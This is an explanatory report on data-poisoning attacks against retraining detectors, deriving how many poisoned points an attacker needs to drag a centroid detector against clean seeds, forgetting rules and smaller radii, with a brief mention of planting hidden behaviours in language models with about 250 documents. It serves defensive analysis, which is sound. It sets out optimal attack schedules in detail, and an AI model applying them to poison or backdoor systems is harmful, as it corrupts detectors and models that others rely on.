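# Clean initial data as a defence against data poisoning, and how the attacker's cost grows with it

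## What is a clean seed, and what is it meant to protect against?

A clean seed is the trusted data on which an operator trains a machine-learning system before anyone else can influence its training data. It is a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. If a learner gives every training point equal weight and already has a hundred thousand clean ones, a few dozen poisoned ones should have little effect. How far this holds depends on the type of learner, what it does with old data and what the attacker wants to achieve. N is the number of points in the seed.

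### Retraining and poisoning

Security systems that learn from data, such as spam filters, intrusion detectors and virus detectors, typically retrain at intervals on new data (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2011). The usual reason is drift, a benign change over time in the data that the system is meant to model. Network traffic, for example, varies with the time of day (Kloft and Laskov, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, 2010). Operators of industrial plants also retrain detectors on operating data because sensor signals drift, according to the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a commercial coding model that its makers retrain on users' reactions to its work, with a new version ready as often as every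 five hours.

When a system retrains automatically on the data it receives, anyone who can send it data can add to its training data. The operator seldom checks each item by hand, since automatic retraining is meant to avoid that work.

NIST distinguishes poisoning, which happens while a model is training, from evasion, which fools a model already in use. A spammer who writes "V1@gra" to slip past a filter, an example from Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, doesn't change the filter, which still catches the same advertisement spelled normally. A poisoner instead sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. The filter trains on them as spam, learns to treat those words as signs of spam, and starts marking the victim's real mail as spam. The damage stays in the model and affects messages the attacker never saw. Nelson, Joseph and colleagues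 did this to the SpamBayes filter in 2008 and made it useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

*Attacks against machine learning*, by the security researcher Bursztein (2018), lists poisoning separately from specially crafted inputs. It identifies the most common form of poisoning seen in practice as "model skewing", in which attackers try to shift the line between what a classifier treats as good and as bad.

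### The centroid detector and how to drag it

Most of the exact results about seeds concern one very simple learner. In a two-dimensional example, each email or network connection is a dot whose position records two measurements, such as message length and number of attachments. The learner draws a circle of fixed radius R around the mean of all the dots. It accepts any new dot inside the circle and flags any dot outside it.

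That is a centroid detector, though real ones use many more than two measurements. The circle then becomes a sphere in many dimensions, which is why some papers call them hypersphere detectors. These detectors need only examples of normal behaviour for training, so they suit problems where attacks are rare or of a new kind. Kloft and Laskov cite uses in intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and jet engine monitoring.

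When a new point x joins the training set, the mean moves a little way towards it. If the old centre is c and the set now holds n points, the new centre is

c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

Without a further precaution, this does not work as a defence, because the step grows with the distance of x from the centre. An attacker facing a set of 99 points could send a single point a hundred radii away and shift the centre by one radius. Designers therefore add an admission rule, under which only points that the current model judges normal join the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, say that a detector with this rule "bootstraps itself". Under the rule, an admitted point lies at most R from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most R/n.

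A clean seed does not stop an attacker from moving the detector's centre, though. Suppose the seed has 99 points with their mean at zero, the detector accepts anything within a radius of 1 of the mean, and the attacker wants it to accept a point at 1.5. The detector would discard that point if the attacker sent it immediately, so the attacker first sends a point at 1, on the edge of the circle. The detector accepts it and retrains, which moves the mean to 0.01 and the edge to 1.01, where the attacker puts the next point. The steps shrink as the set grows (a hundredth of a radius, then a 101st, then a 102nd), but they all move the centre towards the target. After 65 points, all accepted as normal, the centre has moved half a radius and the circle covers the target.

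With a seed of 999 points the same shift takes 649. This is the protection that a seed offers, in its plainest form.

The displacement, d, is the distance the centre has moved towards the attacker's target, measured in radii. In the example, d is 0.5. If a target starts 1 + d radii from the centre, the detector will accept it only once the displacement reaches d. The attacker's best choice at each step, as in the example, is the point where the straight line from the centre to the target crosses the edge, because no other point the detector would accept moves the centre as far towards the target.

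Barreno and colleagues chose this detector because they could analyse it exactly, and they did not present it as the state of the art. The dragging attack also works on more serious systems. Huang and colleagues describe tests on a detector that monitored a backbone network for unusual volumes of traffic, using a statistical method that finds the main directions in which data vary. Each week it retrained on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it had flagged, so it too had an admission rule. The attacker added junk traffic along one route and increased the amount each week. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector began to miss many more attacks within a few weeks. Slower growth took longer to have this effect but was harder to notice. The detector kept only one week of data, so it had no older, trusted data to limit how far new traffic could shift it.

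### A count of points or a share of the data

Attack cost, M, is the number of poisoned points the attacker must get into the training data to reach a stated goal. Points that the admission rule rejects do not count towards M. In the worked example, M is 65 for the goal of moving the centre half a radius. A value of M is meaningful only alongside its goal, because the same attacker needs far fewer points to reach a target just outside the circle.

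A good deal of the literature gives a share instead, the poisoned points as a fraction of the whole training set. With N clean points and M poisoned ones the share is M/(N + M), so anyone who knows N can turn one figure into the other. The trouble begins when N changes. Suppose that an attack needs a fixed share s. Then

M = sN/(1 − s),

and the cost rises in step with the seed. The attack on SpamBayes needed 1% of the training data. For a filter that started with 10,000 messages this came to 101 poisoned emails, a figure that Nelson gives. If 1% were what mattered, a filter with a million clean messages would force the attacker to send about 10,100.

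But an experiment at one size cannot show whether the attack depended on the proportion of poisoned emails (1%) or their number (101). If the attack works by showing the learner a pattern a certain number of times, 101 emails might work just as well against the larger filter, and the extra clean data would not have helped. Attacks that plant some hidden behaviours in large language models appear to work this way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried, though these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

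Old theoretical limits need the same care. Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for a learner to keep its error rate below ε in general, the attacker's fraction of the training points must stay below ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, that is about 4.8%. The limit is stated as a fraction, without reference to a seed, but putting it into the formula above gives M = εN, so the number of poisoned points needed to reach it grows with the number of clean ones. A learner with 100,000 clean points loses its guarantee at 5,000 poisoned ones, and one with 200,000 loses it at 10,000. No general guarantee is possible once the attacker reaches this limit, but an attacker with fewer points may still succeed, because a particular learner can be weaker than the limit allows.

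A count is also closer to a measure of the attacker's work, such as sending emails or editing pages. A share measures how much of a channel the attacker controls. If a system steadily receives honest data, the attacker's share of incoming points can matter more than their share of everything stored.

### Weight, yardstick and safe state

An operator who has some trusted data can use it in more than one way, and the amount needed depends on the use.

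When trusted data are used as weight, they are part of the training set, and later data must outweigh them. The 99 points in the example were used this way, and this is what "clean seed" means. The protection depends entirely on the seed's size, since each poisoned point has 1/n of the influence.

The operator can also set trusted data aside and use it to check later data or the retrained model. Barreno and colleagues suggested a test set of known intrusions and variants of them. If the learner misclassifies unusually many after retraining, it has probably been tampered with. In a finer-grained version, which NIST lists among the standard defences, the operator tests each new sample and excludes it if training on it lowers accuracy. Jackson and colleagues run every new version of their coding model through fixed evaluations before release. A trusted reference set can be much smaller than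 the data it is used to check, but it must contain the kind of case the attacker is targeting. An attack aimed at one unusual input may not change the test scores.

The last use of a clean seed is to provide a safe state to return to. The operator keeps a copy of the model as it was after training on the seed, and restores it if poisoning is discovered. For this purpose, the seed only has to be large enough to make the restored model usable. Restoring the copy discards everything the model has learned since, including what it learned from honest data. Somebody also has to notice the attack first, which is difficult with the dragging attack.

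A company can easily combine these uses. For example, it might train on a large seed, hold back a thousand trusted cases for testing and store the original model. But the uses fail in different circumstances, so evidence that trusted cases work for testing doesn't show that training on a large seed protects a model from poisoning.

### The virus detector of 2005

The study of seeded detectors grew out of an oversight in the design of an email virus detector, which Blaine Nelson and four colleagues at Berkeley built in the mid-2000s. The system reduced each outgoing message to seven numbers, including the number of attached files and the sender's sending rate, and looked for messages unlike normal ones. A second classifier then sorted the suspicious messages into viral and harmless. In tests on six viruses, the two stages together classified about 99% of messages correctly. The designers had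 considered viruses that might change their behaviour to escape detection, but Nelson wrote five years later that they "never considered that our training data may be contaminated by malicious data".

Nelson took up that question in a 2005 master's thesis. The virus detector's boundary was more complicated than a sphere, so Nelson analysed the mathematically simpler centroid detector instead, hoping to extend the results later. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) credit the thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph with the first analysis of the centroid detector. Kearns and Li had published earlier work on malicious training data more than a decade before.

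The clean seed was added to the model to fix a weakness. In the simplest version, which Barreno and colleagues set out, the detector has no honest data when the attack begins, so a single poisoned point can move the centre by a full radius. That one point is enough to make the detector accept any target less than one radius beyond its edge. If the detector instead starts with N honest points, the number of poisoned points the attacker needs is proportional to N even for small displacements, and it rises steeply for large ones.

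### What the analysis assumes about the attacker

One of three assumptions that recur in this work is that the attacker knows the model's algorithm, its radius and the current position of its centre. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. Kloft and Laskov add that, in practice, an attacker who can listen in on the same traffic as the detector can train a close copy of it.

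The attacker can add data but cannot change or delete what is already there. Kloft and Laskov describe this in terms borrowed from file permissions, where the attacker may "append" but not "write". For example, a web server's stored data may be secure, but the operator cannot prevent strangers from sending requests.

The attacker arrives after the seed is complete. Nelson also favoured the attacker by assuming that every new point from then on comes from the attacker. An attacker with less knowledge or control would need at least as many points, so the calculated number is a minimum. Nelson's assumption of a full-memory learner, which keeps every admitted point for ever with equal weight, helps the defender because the seed points are never discarded or given less weight than later ones.

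The defence depends most on the assumption about timing, which the operator has to make true. Poison that gets into the seed has the same lasting influence as the honest points around it, and later honest data must then outweigh it. A company's own mail archive may have a date before which nobody had a reason to tamper with it. Text from the public web has no such date, because an attacker can alter pages long before anyone collects them.

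## How many points must an attacker add to move a seeded detector?

If every point arriving after the seed comes from the attacker, the attack cost depends on the size of the seed, N, the displacement wanted, d, and the number of times the detector retrains during the attack, T. For a full-memory learner, Barreno and colleagues gave a lower bound that applies however often the detector retrains:

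M ≥ N(e^d − 1),

where e is about 2.718. With a seed of 1,000 points, moving the centre half a radius takes about 649 poisoned points, and moving it three radii takes about 19,000. Nelson gives a second, higher bound for an attacker who has only a limited number of retrainings to work with. Both follow from the way a mean changes when new points join it.

### Where to put a single point

The best place for a poisoned point is on the sphere's edge, directly towards the target. There it moves the centre of a set of n points towards the target by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the most that the admission rule allows. A point on the edge at 60 degrees to the line towards the target moves the centre half as far in that direction.

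Against a full-memory learner, an attacker can't gain by accepting a poor step now in return for larger ones later, because the size of the next step depends on how many points the learner has stored, not on where they lie. Kloft and Laskov, who prove the one-step result in much the same way, note that the greedy choice is also best over the whole attack.

The attack therefore takes place along a single line, from the seed's mean to the target, so the formula does not depend on how many measurements the detector uses. It holds for a circle and for a sphere in two hundred dimensions.

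The derivation also assumes that the radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption on the grounds that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms. They add that a detector which adjusted its own radius would let attackers poison the radius too.

### What a batch of points does

If a detector retrains each night, everything the attacker sends during the day meets the same sphere, and the best position is the same for the whole batch. When a points at the edge join S points already stored, the centre moves by

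a/(S + a) radii,

which is the batch's share of the accumulated data. For example, a batch of 250 points added to a seed of 1,000 makes up a fifth of the resulting 1,250 and moves the centre a fifth of a radius. If the detector retrained after every point, the same 250 would move it 0.223 radii, because each point could go on an edge that had already shifted a little.

One retraining always moves the centre by less than one radius, because a batch is only part of the training set. Adding a million poisoned points at once to a seed of 1,000 moves it 0.999 radii. The total distance in radii, d, must therefore be smaller than the number of retrainings, T. An attacker who wants to move the centre three radii needs at least four retrainings, however many points they add.

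### How to divide the points between retrainings

An attacker with a limited number of retrainings must choose the size of each batch. A larger batch moves the centre further straight away, but its points stay in the training set. Barreno and colleagues say these points "weigh down" the sphere, making it harder to move later.

With a seed of 1,000 points, 3,000 poisoned points and two retrainings, the centre moves 0.75 radii if the attacker sends everything before the first retraining. Sending 2,000 points and then 1,000 moves it 0.917 radii, and two batches of 1,500 move it 0.975. The best division is 1,000 followed by 2,000, which moves it exactly one radius and doubles the training set at each retraining, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000.

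The same holds for any number of retrainings: the training set should grow by the same factor each time. To see why, write S₀ for the size of the seed and S₁, S₂ and so on for the size of the training set after each retraining, up to S_T = N + M. The first batch makes up 1 − S₀/S₁ of the data, the second 1 − S₁/S₂, and so on. Adding these shares gives the total displacement:

d = T − (S₀/S₁ + S₁/S₂ + … + S_(T−1)/S_T).

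The attacker wants the sum in brackets to be as small as possible. The attacker can vary the individual fractions but not their product, because multiplying them cancels all the intermediate sizes and leaves N/(N + M). Positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are all equal. In the example the product is 1/4, and the equal fractions 1/2 and 1/2 add up to 1, whereas 1/4 and 1 add up to 1.25.

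Each fraction should therefore be the T-th root of N/(N + M). The largest displacement that M points can achieve in T retrainings is then

d = T[1 − (N/(N + M))^(1/T)],

and solving for M gives Nelson's bound:

M ≥ N[(1 − d/T)^(−T) − 1], for d less than T.

The ideal batch sizes are seldom whole numbers, so a real attack may need slightly more points than this.

How the attacker divides the points among retrainings matters a good deal for large displacements. To move a seed of 1,000 points by three radii in five retrainings, the attacker should make the training set grow by a factor of 2.5 each time. This takes batches of 1,500, 3,750, 9,375, about 23,400 and about 58,600 points, each of which moves the centre 0.6 radii. The same total in five equal batches would move it only 2.2 radii. For a displacement of half a radius, the ideal batches grow only from about 111 points to 169, and equal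 batches do almost as well.

### The same problem as a stack of blocks

Nelson found this solution by treating the attack as a version of an old puzzle, in which the player stacks blocks at the edge of a table so that the top one sticks out as far as possible. With identical blocks, the top one can stick out half its length beyond the block below, the second a quarter, the third a sixth, and so on. These distances shrink, but their sum has no upper limit. Four blocks are enough to get the top one completely past the table's edge, and 31 are enough to get it one block length further.

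In Nelson's version each block is 2R long, so its centre of mass is R from either end. In the best stack, the centre of mass of all the blocks above a given block lies exactly over that block's outer end. Including that block, whose own centre of mass is R further in, moves the centre of mass inwards by R times the block's share of their combined weight.

The batch formula also describes a stack of overhanging blocks. Each block represents a batch, its weight is the number of points in that batch, and the stack's total overhang is the distance the detector's centre has moved. The seed is an extra weight of N resting on the outer end of the top block. If N is 1,000, a block of weight 1 can add only R/1,001 to the overhang. A builder limited to five blocks has to make each one heavier than the last, just as the attacker has to make each batch larger.

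### When the attacker can wait

The attacker needs fewer points when the detector is retrained more times. As T grows, (1 − d/T)^(−T) falls towards e^d, so Nelson's bound falls towards N(e^d − 1). The attacker needs the fewest points when sending one before each retraining.

For this one-at-a-time attack, Kloft and Laskov reach the same result by adding up the steps. The first poisoned point moves the centre 1/(N + 1) of a radius, the second 1/(N + 2), and so on, so that after M points

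d = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M).

This is a section of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and it equals the sum of the first N + M terms minus the sum of the first N. The sum of the first m terms is the natural logarithm of m plus a remainder that gets smaller as m increases. The remainder for N + M terms is therefore smaller than the one for N terms, and the difference between the two sums is at most ln(N + M) − ln N. That gives

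d ≤ ln(1 + M/N).

Solving this for M gives N(e^d − 1) again. The logarithmic form makes it easy to calculate how far a given attacker can move the centre. An attacker who sends as many points as the seed contains can move it at most 0.69 radii. Sending ten times as many points as the seed contains moves it at most 2.4 radii, and sending a hundred times as many moves it at most 4.6.

### The cost against a seed of 1,000

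The table gives the bound on M for a seed of 1,000 points, to the nearest whole point.

| Displacement d | 1 retraining | 5 retrainings | 10 retrainings | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 106 | 106 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 694 | 670 | 649 |
| 1 | impossible | 2,052 | 1,868 | 1,718 |
| 2 | impossible | 11,860 | 8,313 | 6,389 |
| 3 | impossible | 96,656 | 34,401 | 19,086 |

The bounds in the last column are very close to the number of points an attacker needs. By an exact sum of the steps, an attacker who sends one point at a time needs 650 points to move the detector half a radius, one more than the bound, and 19,096 to move it three radii, ten more than the bound.

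Limiting retraining helps more when the attacker must move the detector farther. To move it three radii, an attacker limited to five retrainings needs about five times as many points as one with no limit. To move it a tenth of a radius, the attacker needs 106 points with five retrainings and 105 with no limit. Even a limit of one retraining raises the number only to 111.

The limit also weakens over time. A detector that retrains weekly gives a patient attacker 52 retrainings in a year, and moving it three radii in that time takes about 21,000 points, only a tenth more than the minimum. Retraining less often therefore helps mainly against distant targets and attackers in a hurry, and it makes the model slower to follow drift.

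### A warning about units

Anyone who takes these formulas from the original sources should check how each source measures distance. Barreno and colleagues use displacement divided by the radius, which is d in this report's notation. Nelson describes D as a number of radii but writes the bound with D/R, which is correct only if D is a distance in the units of the data.

A reader who follows the description and enters the displacement in radii into the formula will divide by the radius twice. For a detector with a radius of 2 units, a seed of 1,000 points and a displacement of three radii, this mistake gives 3,482 added points instead of 19,086. A test on a standardised example won't reveal the error, because the two versions agree when R is 1. Kloft and Laskov measure displacement in radii, but they write n for the size of the seed and i for the number of poisoned points.

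### The detector without a seed

Most of the 2006 analysis by Barreno and colleagues concerns the unseeded detector, in which the first poisoned point moves the centre a full radius. Setting N to zero in the seeded formula gives only the trivial bound M ≥ 0.

After the first step, however, the attacker's own point acts as a seed of size one, and d − 1 radii remain. Putting those values into the seeded formula, and counting the first point as well, gives the 2006 result:

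M ≥ e^(d−1).

The opening point uses up the first of the T retrainings, so the same substitution gives ((T − 1)/(T − d))^(T−1) points. Moving the centre three radii in five retrainings therefore takes 16 points. The attacker sends one point, then batches of one, two, four and eight. Each of these four batches doubles the set and moves the centre half a radius. With a seed of 1,000 points, the same displacement in the same number of retrainings takes 96,656 points.

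An attacker who can wait can move the unseeded detector three radii with 11 points. The bound of e², or about 7.4, is looser than the bound for the seeded detector, because the early steps are so large that the logarithm approximates their sum poorly.

The number of points an attacker must add grows exponentially with the distance to the target, with or without a seed. A seed increases this number at every distance, by a factor of about 2.7N for distant targets. It also removes the free first step, which matters most for nearby targets.

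### Proportional to the seed, exponential in the distance

In the formula M ≥ N(e^d − 1), the number of points an attacker needs is proportional to the size of the seed, N. Doubling the seed doubles that number, whatever the target. Only d is in the exponent, so the formula does not mean that a seed gives exponential protection.

The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the detector must move, because the attacker's earlier points also hold it in place. Each additional radius requires the whole training set, including all the poison sent so far, to grow by a factor of about 2.7. After three radii, a detector that started with 1,000 clean points is held in place by those and about 19,000 poisoned ones. If the learner discards old data, these points no longer accumulate, and the number needed no longer grows exponentially.

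By the same formula, an attacker who wants to move the centroid by d radii must supply at least 1 − e^(−d) of the final training set, which is 9.5% for a tenth of a radius, 39% for half a radius and 95% for three radii. This share does not depend on N, so the number of points needed to move a full-memory centroid detector a given distance grows in proportion to the size of the seed.

When d is small, e^d − 1 is almost equal to d, so the attacker must add roughly N times d points. Doubling the distance multiplies the number of points by e^d + 1. This factor is 2.1 when the starting distance is a tenth of a radius, close to the 2 that simple proportion would give, and rises to 21 at three radii.

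Kloft and Laskov conclude from the formula that the attacker's effort grows "prohibitively fast" as attacks become easier to separate from harmless data. But their measurements suggest that real attacks may lie too close to harmless data for this to help. They recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute and trained a centroid detector on 1,000 of them, setting the radius so that about one harmless request in a thousand fell outside. Then they measured the distance to 20 kinds of real exploit from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems.

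All 20 exploits lay within a fifth of a radius of the edge. The nearest, an attack on a program called WebAdmin, was 0.058 radii outside, and the farthest, on Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, was 0.179. If that detector had kept all its data, an attacker would have needed between 60 and 196 poisoned requests, according to the formula, to make it accept these exploits. The institute received about 14,500 requests a day, so even 196 would have been little more than 1% of one day's traffic. The seed would have had to be about 167,000 for the WebAdmin attack to require 10,000 poisoned requests.

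These distances come from one institute and one way of measuring requests, and the same exploits could lie further out with another detector. Kloft and Laskov scaled every request to the same length before comparing it with the others, which limits how far even a very strange request can lie from the centre. An operator who wants to rely on the exponential needs to confirm, by measuring on the detector in use, that the attacks of interest are several radii away.

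In practice, an attacker needs somewhat more points, because the ideal point on the edge may not correspond to any real email or web request and the attacker has to send something close to it instead. Kloft and Laskov estimate that this multiplies the number of points needed by a moderate constant. In their experiments with real requests, against a detector with limited memory, these approximations roughly halved the speed of the attack.

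For a full-memory learner, halving every step increases the number of points the attacker needs by as much as doubling the distance would. The attack on the IIS server would then take about 430 requests instead of 196, which fits the description of a moderate constant. At a distance of three radii, the number of points would rise from 19,086 to about 402,000. Halving the steps, too, therefore helps the defender least when the target is close. Separately, honest data arriving during the attack can hold the centre back even when the seed is small.

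### Why a smaller radius also helps

Barreno and colleagues observe that a tightly fitted sphere is harder to poison, because the difficulty depends on how far the centre must move relative to the radius. With a smaller radius, the target lies further outside the edge, so the centre has to move further. Each poisoned point also moves the centre a shorter distance, because the detector only accepts points within the radius.

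If the target is a distance L from the original centre, the displacement needed is d = L/R − 1. With L = 1.5, a seed of 1,000 and a radius of 1, d is 0.5 and the attacker must add 649 points. Reducing the radius to 0.75 raises d to 1 and the number of points to 1,718. Reducing it to 0.5 raises d to 2 and the number of points to 6,389. To get that much protection with a radius of 1, the operator would need a seed of nearly 10,000.

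Reducing the radius is especially useful for nearby targets, where protection otherwise requires a lot of extra clean data. For a target at 1.1, cutting the radius from 1 to 0.9 raises the number of points the attacker must add from 105 to 249. To get the same increase by adding clean data, the operator would have to more than double the seed. But the sphere still has to cover the honest data, and every reduction in the radius leaves more honest points outside, where they cause false alarms and the admission rule keeps them out of the training set.

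## What happens when the learner forgets old data?

Many detectors keep a fixed number of points, n, and drop an old point whenever they admit a new one. If every incoming point comes from the attacker, moving the centre of such a detector by d radii takes only

M = n × d

poisoned points, instead of the n(e^d − 1) that a full-memory learner requires. Kloft and Laskov proved this for the centroid detector. The cost is still proportional to the amount of data the detector holds, but it no longer grows exponentially with distance.

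### Why detectors drop old points

A full-memory learner responds less to each new point as it accumulates data. A new point has a weight of one thousandth in the mean when the learner holds a thousand points, and one millionth when it holds a million. This slows the attacker, but it slows the learner's response to legitimate changes just as much. If a company's web traffic changes in the second year, the mean will still mostly reflect traffic from the first.

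For this reason, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, call permanent memory unrealistic. In their longer paper, they add that remembering everything "essentially defeats the main purpose" of a detector that learns as it runs. Storage isn't the obstacle, because a full-memory centroid detector stores only its centre and a count of its points.

Commercial systems do forget old data. The anomaly detector in CloudWatch, Amazon's cloud monitoring service, trains on up to two weeks of past data. Face ID, which unlocks iPhones, adds new measurements as the owner's face changes. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, when the phone adds a measurement after a successful match, it uses that measurement for a limited number of further matches and then discards it.

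### Where the full-memory proof fails

The simplest way to forget is to remove no particular point. When a new point x arrives, the detector takes out one point's worth of its current mean and puts x in its place:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

This is the usual formula for updating a mean, except that n stays constant. The attacker's best position is still on the edge of the sphere, directly towards the target. A point there lies one radius from the centre, so it moves the centre by 1/n of a radius.

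The exponential bound for a full-memory learner depends on these steps shrinking as the training set grows. With a finite window, the training set stays the same size, so each step is 1/n and M steps add up to M/n.

Suppose the seed of 1,000 points from the earlier examples fills a window of 1,000. Moving the centre half a radius now takes 500 poisoned points instead of 649, and moving it three radii takes 3,000 instead of 19,086. Each further radius takes another 1,000 points, however far the centre has already moved.

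The seed accounts for 61% of the mean once the centre has moved half a radius, and 5% once it has moved three radii. The percentages are almost the same for a full-memory learner, because in both cases a step of a thousandth of a radius reduces the seed's share by a thousandth of its current value. But diluting the seed takes the attacker more effort with a full-memory learner, which never drops the seed, so the attacker has to outweigh it with new data. A finite-window learner discards most of the seed during the first 3,000 updates.

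### Fading weights

Some learners have no window but give old data steadily less weight. At each update they multiply the old centre by 1 − λ and add λ times the new point, where λ is a small update rate:

c′ = (1 − λ)c + λx.

With λ = 1/n, this is the same as the rule above, so a learner with fading weights behaves like one with a window of about 1/λ points, and the attack cost is d/λ. At an update rate of λ = 0.001, the window is about 1,000 points and the seed loses half its weight after 693 updates.

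The size of the seed does not appear in this formula. An operator could calculate the starting centre from a million clean points, but if λ is 0.001, 500 poisoned points will still move it half a radius. The extra clean data make the starting centre more accurate but do not stop it from moving. The same is true of a seed larger than the window. To force the attacker to use more poisoned points, the operator has to enlarge the window itself, which is the compromise Kloft and Laskov suggest, but the centre then follows legitimate changes in the data more slowly.

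A learner can store all its data and still give recent samples more weight. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, studied attackers who wear specially coloured glasses to shift a face-recognition system's record of its owner towards their own faces. One of the systems kept every accepted sample but gave the newest about 148 times the weight of the oldest. The researchers expected this weighting to speed up the poisoning, because the owner's enrolment samples lose weight first.

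### Choosing which point to remove

A detector that stores its individual points can drop any one of them. If it drops one at random, the removed point lies on average at the current centre, so the expected displacement is again M/n, although any single attack may progress slightly faster or slower.

Dropping the oldest point is the natural choice for following drift. Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent to the averaging rule, because the attacker knows in advance what the detector will remove. The cost is indeed still linear for distant targets, but the attack goes faster. At first the detector removes seed points, which lie around the original centre, and replaces them with points one radius ahead of the current one. The gap between the two widens as the centre moves. While seed points remain in the window, the displacement is

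d = (1 + 1/n)^M − 1,

which grows faster than M/n. After n updates the seed has gone completely, and the centre has moved about 1.7 radii.

From then on the window holds only poisoned points, in a line towards the target with the oldest at the back. Each new point goes one radius ahead of the mean. Since the mean is near the middle of the line, the line settles at a length of about two radii. Replacing all n points moves the line forward by its own length, so in the long run the attacker moves the mean about two radii for every n points, twice as far as under the averaging rule.

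The table shows the number of poisoned points for a seed and window of 1,000.

| Displacement d | Full memory | Average or random point removed | Oldest point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 406 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

These figures are for a detector that retrains after every point. Retraining less often slows the attack on the oldest-first detector, but the number of points the attacker needs still doesn't grow exponentially with the distance the centre moves. If the detector waits until it has 1,000 new points and then replaces the whole window, the attacker can put them all on the edge and move the centre one radius each time. Moving it three radii then takes three retrainings and 3,000 points.

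### Removing the nearest neighbour

The remaining rule drops whichever stored point is closest to the new one. This looked more promising as a defence, because an attacker who kept placing points on the edge nearest the target would mostly overwrite their own previous point, which lies only a thousandth of a radius behind. The centre would then move by a thousandth of that distance, or a millionth of a radius, and the legitimate points elsewhere would survive.

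But the attacker can choose which point to overwrite. Each stored point has a Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other stored point, and a new point that lands there replaces it. For each cell, the attacker finds the location inside the sphere that is farthest ahead of the stored point in the direction of the target. The attacker then uses the cell with the largest lead, and the centre moves by that lead divided by n.

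Sometimes a cell ends up entirely outside the moving sphere. The detector rejects any new point that lands there, so nothing can replace the cell's stored point, which stays in the window permanently and slows the attack. The attacker has to watch for cells that are about to leave the sphere and overwrite their points first, even when another cell offers a larger step.

Kloft and Laskov showed that this method gives the largest single step, but they could not show that it is the best plan for a whole attack, so they tested it by simulation. They drew 100 starting points from a bell-shaped distribution, set the radius so that about one honest point in a thousand would fall outside, and chose a random direction for the attack. Then they ran 500 attack steps, enough to replace the window five times. They repeated this in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions and averaged ten runs for each.

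The centre moved at a steady rate in every case, so this rule doesn't restore the exponential growth in the attacker's effort either. The rate depended on the number of dimensions. With the fewest dimensions, the centre moved about as far as the full-memory bound allows, which is 1.8 radii after 500 points. In 100 dimensions, it moved faster than it would have under the averaging rule, which would have moved it five radii.

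The reason is the amount of empty space around each point. Suppose n equal cells fill the sphere of radius R, and treat each as a small ball. In k dimensions, volume grows with the k-th power of the radius, so each cell has a radius of about R/n^(1/k). With 100 points, this is 0.1R in two dimensions, 0.56R in eight and 0.95R in a hundred. In two dimensions, an attacker's point always has a close neighbour to overwrite, so the attacker gains little. In a hundred dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away, and replacing it moves the centre almost as much as replacing a freely chosen point would.

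This estimate is rough because it never gives a step larger than R/n, while the simulated attack in 100 dimensions exceeded that rate. The attack can do so because an overwritten point can lie behind the centre. Once the dimensions outnumber the stored points, adding more dimensions no longer helps the attacker, since the best position always lies in the space spanned by those points and the direction of the target.

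### The test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov then attacked a nearest-neighbour detector, using the Fraunhofer web requests and the 20 Metasploit exploits as data. The requests averaged 489 bytes, and the researchers used a sample of 2,950 as normal traffic. They recorded 69 examples of the exploits by running them in a virtual network, and changed details such as web addresses to match the institute's own server.

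The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. There are almost 17 million possible sequences, but real requests use them in similar combinations, and about 250 dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. Even in 250 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour rule offers little protection.

For each exploit, they trained a detector on 250 normal requests and added poisoned ones until it accepted the exploit. To approximate the ideal poisoned points, they joined pieces of normal requests in roughly the right proportions. An attacker could hide this text in a part of the request that the server ignores, but the resulting requests can be long, and a watchful operator might notice them.

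Building requests this way slowed the attacks, but all 20 still succeeded after overwriting 2% to 35% of the seed, or roughly 5 to 88 requests.

This test shows that the attack works with real requests against a detector that forgets. It can't show that forgetting made the detector much easier to attack, because the targets were so close that the bounds with and without forgetting are almost the same. With a window of 1,000, the finite-window formula gives 58 poisoned requests for the nearest exploit and 179 for the farthest, compared with 60 and 196 with full memory. Keeping every request forever would therefore increase the number of poisoned requests needed by less than 10%.

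### A test at longer distances

Face recognition is a clearer comparison, because two people's faces can be much further apart than an exploit and a normal web request. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues photographed 40 people 60 times each and built a simple system that stored the average of ten images per person. The system accepted a new image if it was close enough to the average, and updated the average if the image was closer still. They simulated an attacker who holds printed, altered faces up to the camera until the victim's stored average has become the attacker's own, and tried all 1,560 pairings of attacker and victim.

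With the averaging rule and a window of ten, most attacks finished after 10 to 20 images. That corresponds to a displacement of one to two radii, for which the full-memory formula predicts about 17 to 64 images. Attacks did take many more images when the system used full memory. Starting with five images per person instead of ten halved the number of attack images needed under both rules, as both formulas predict.

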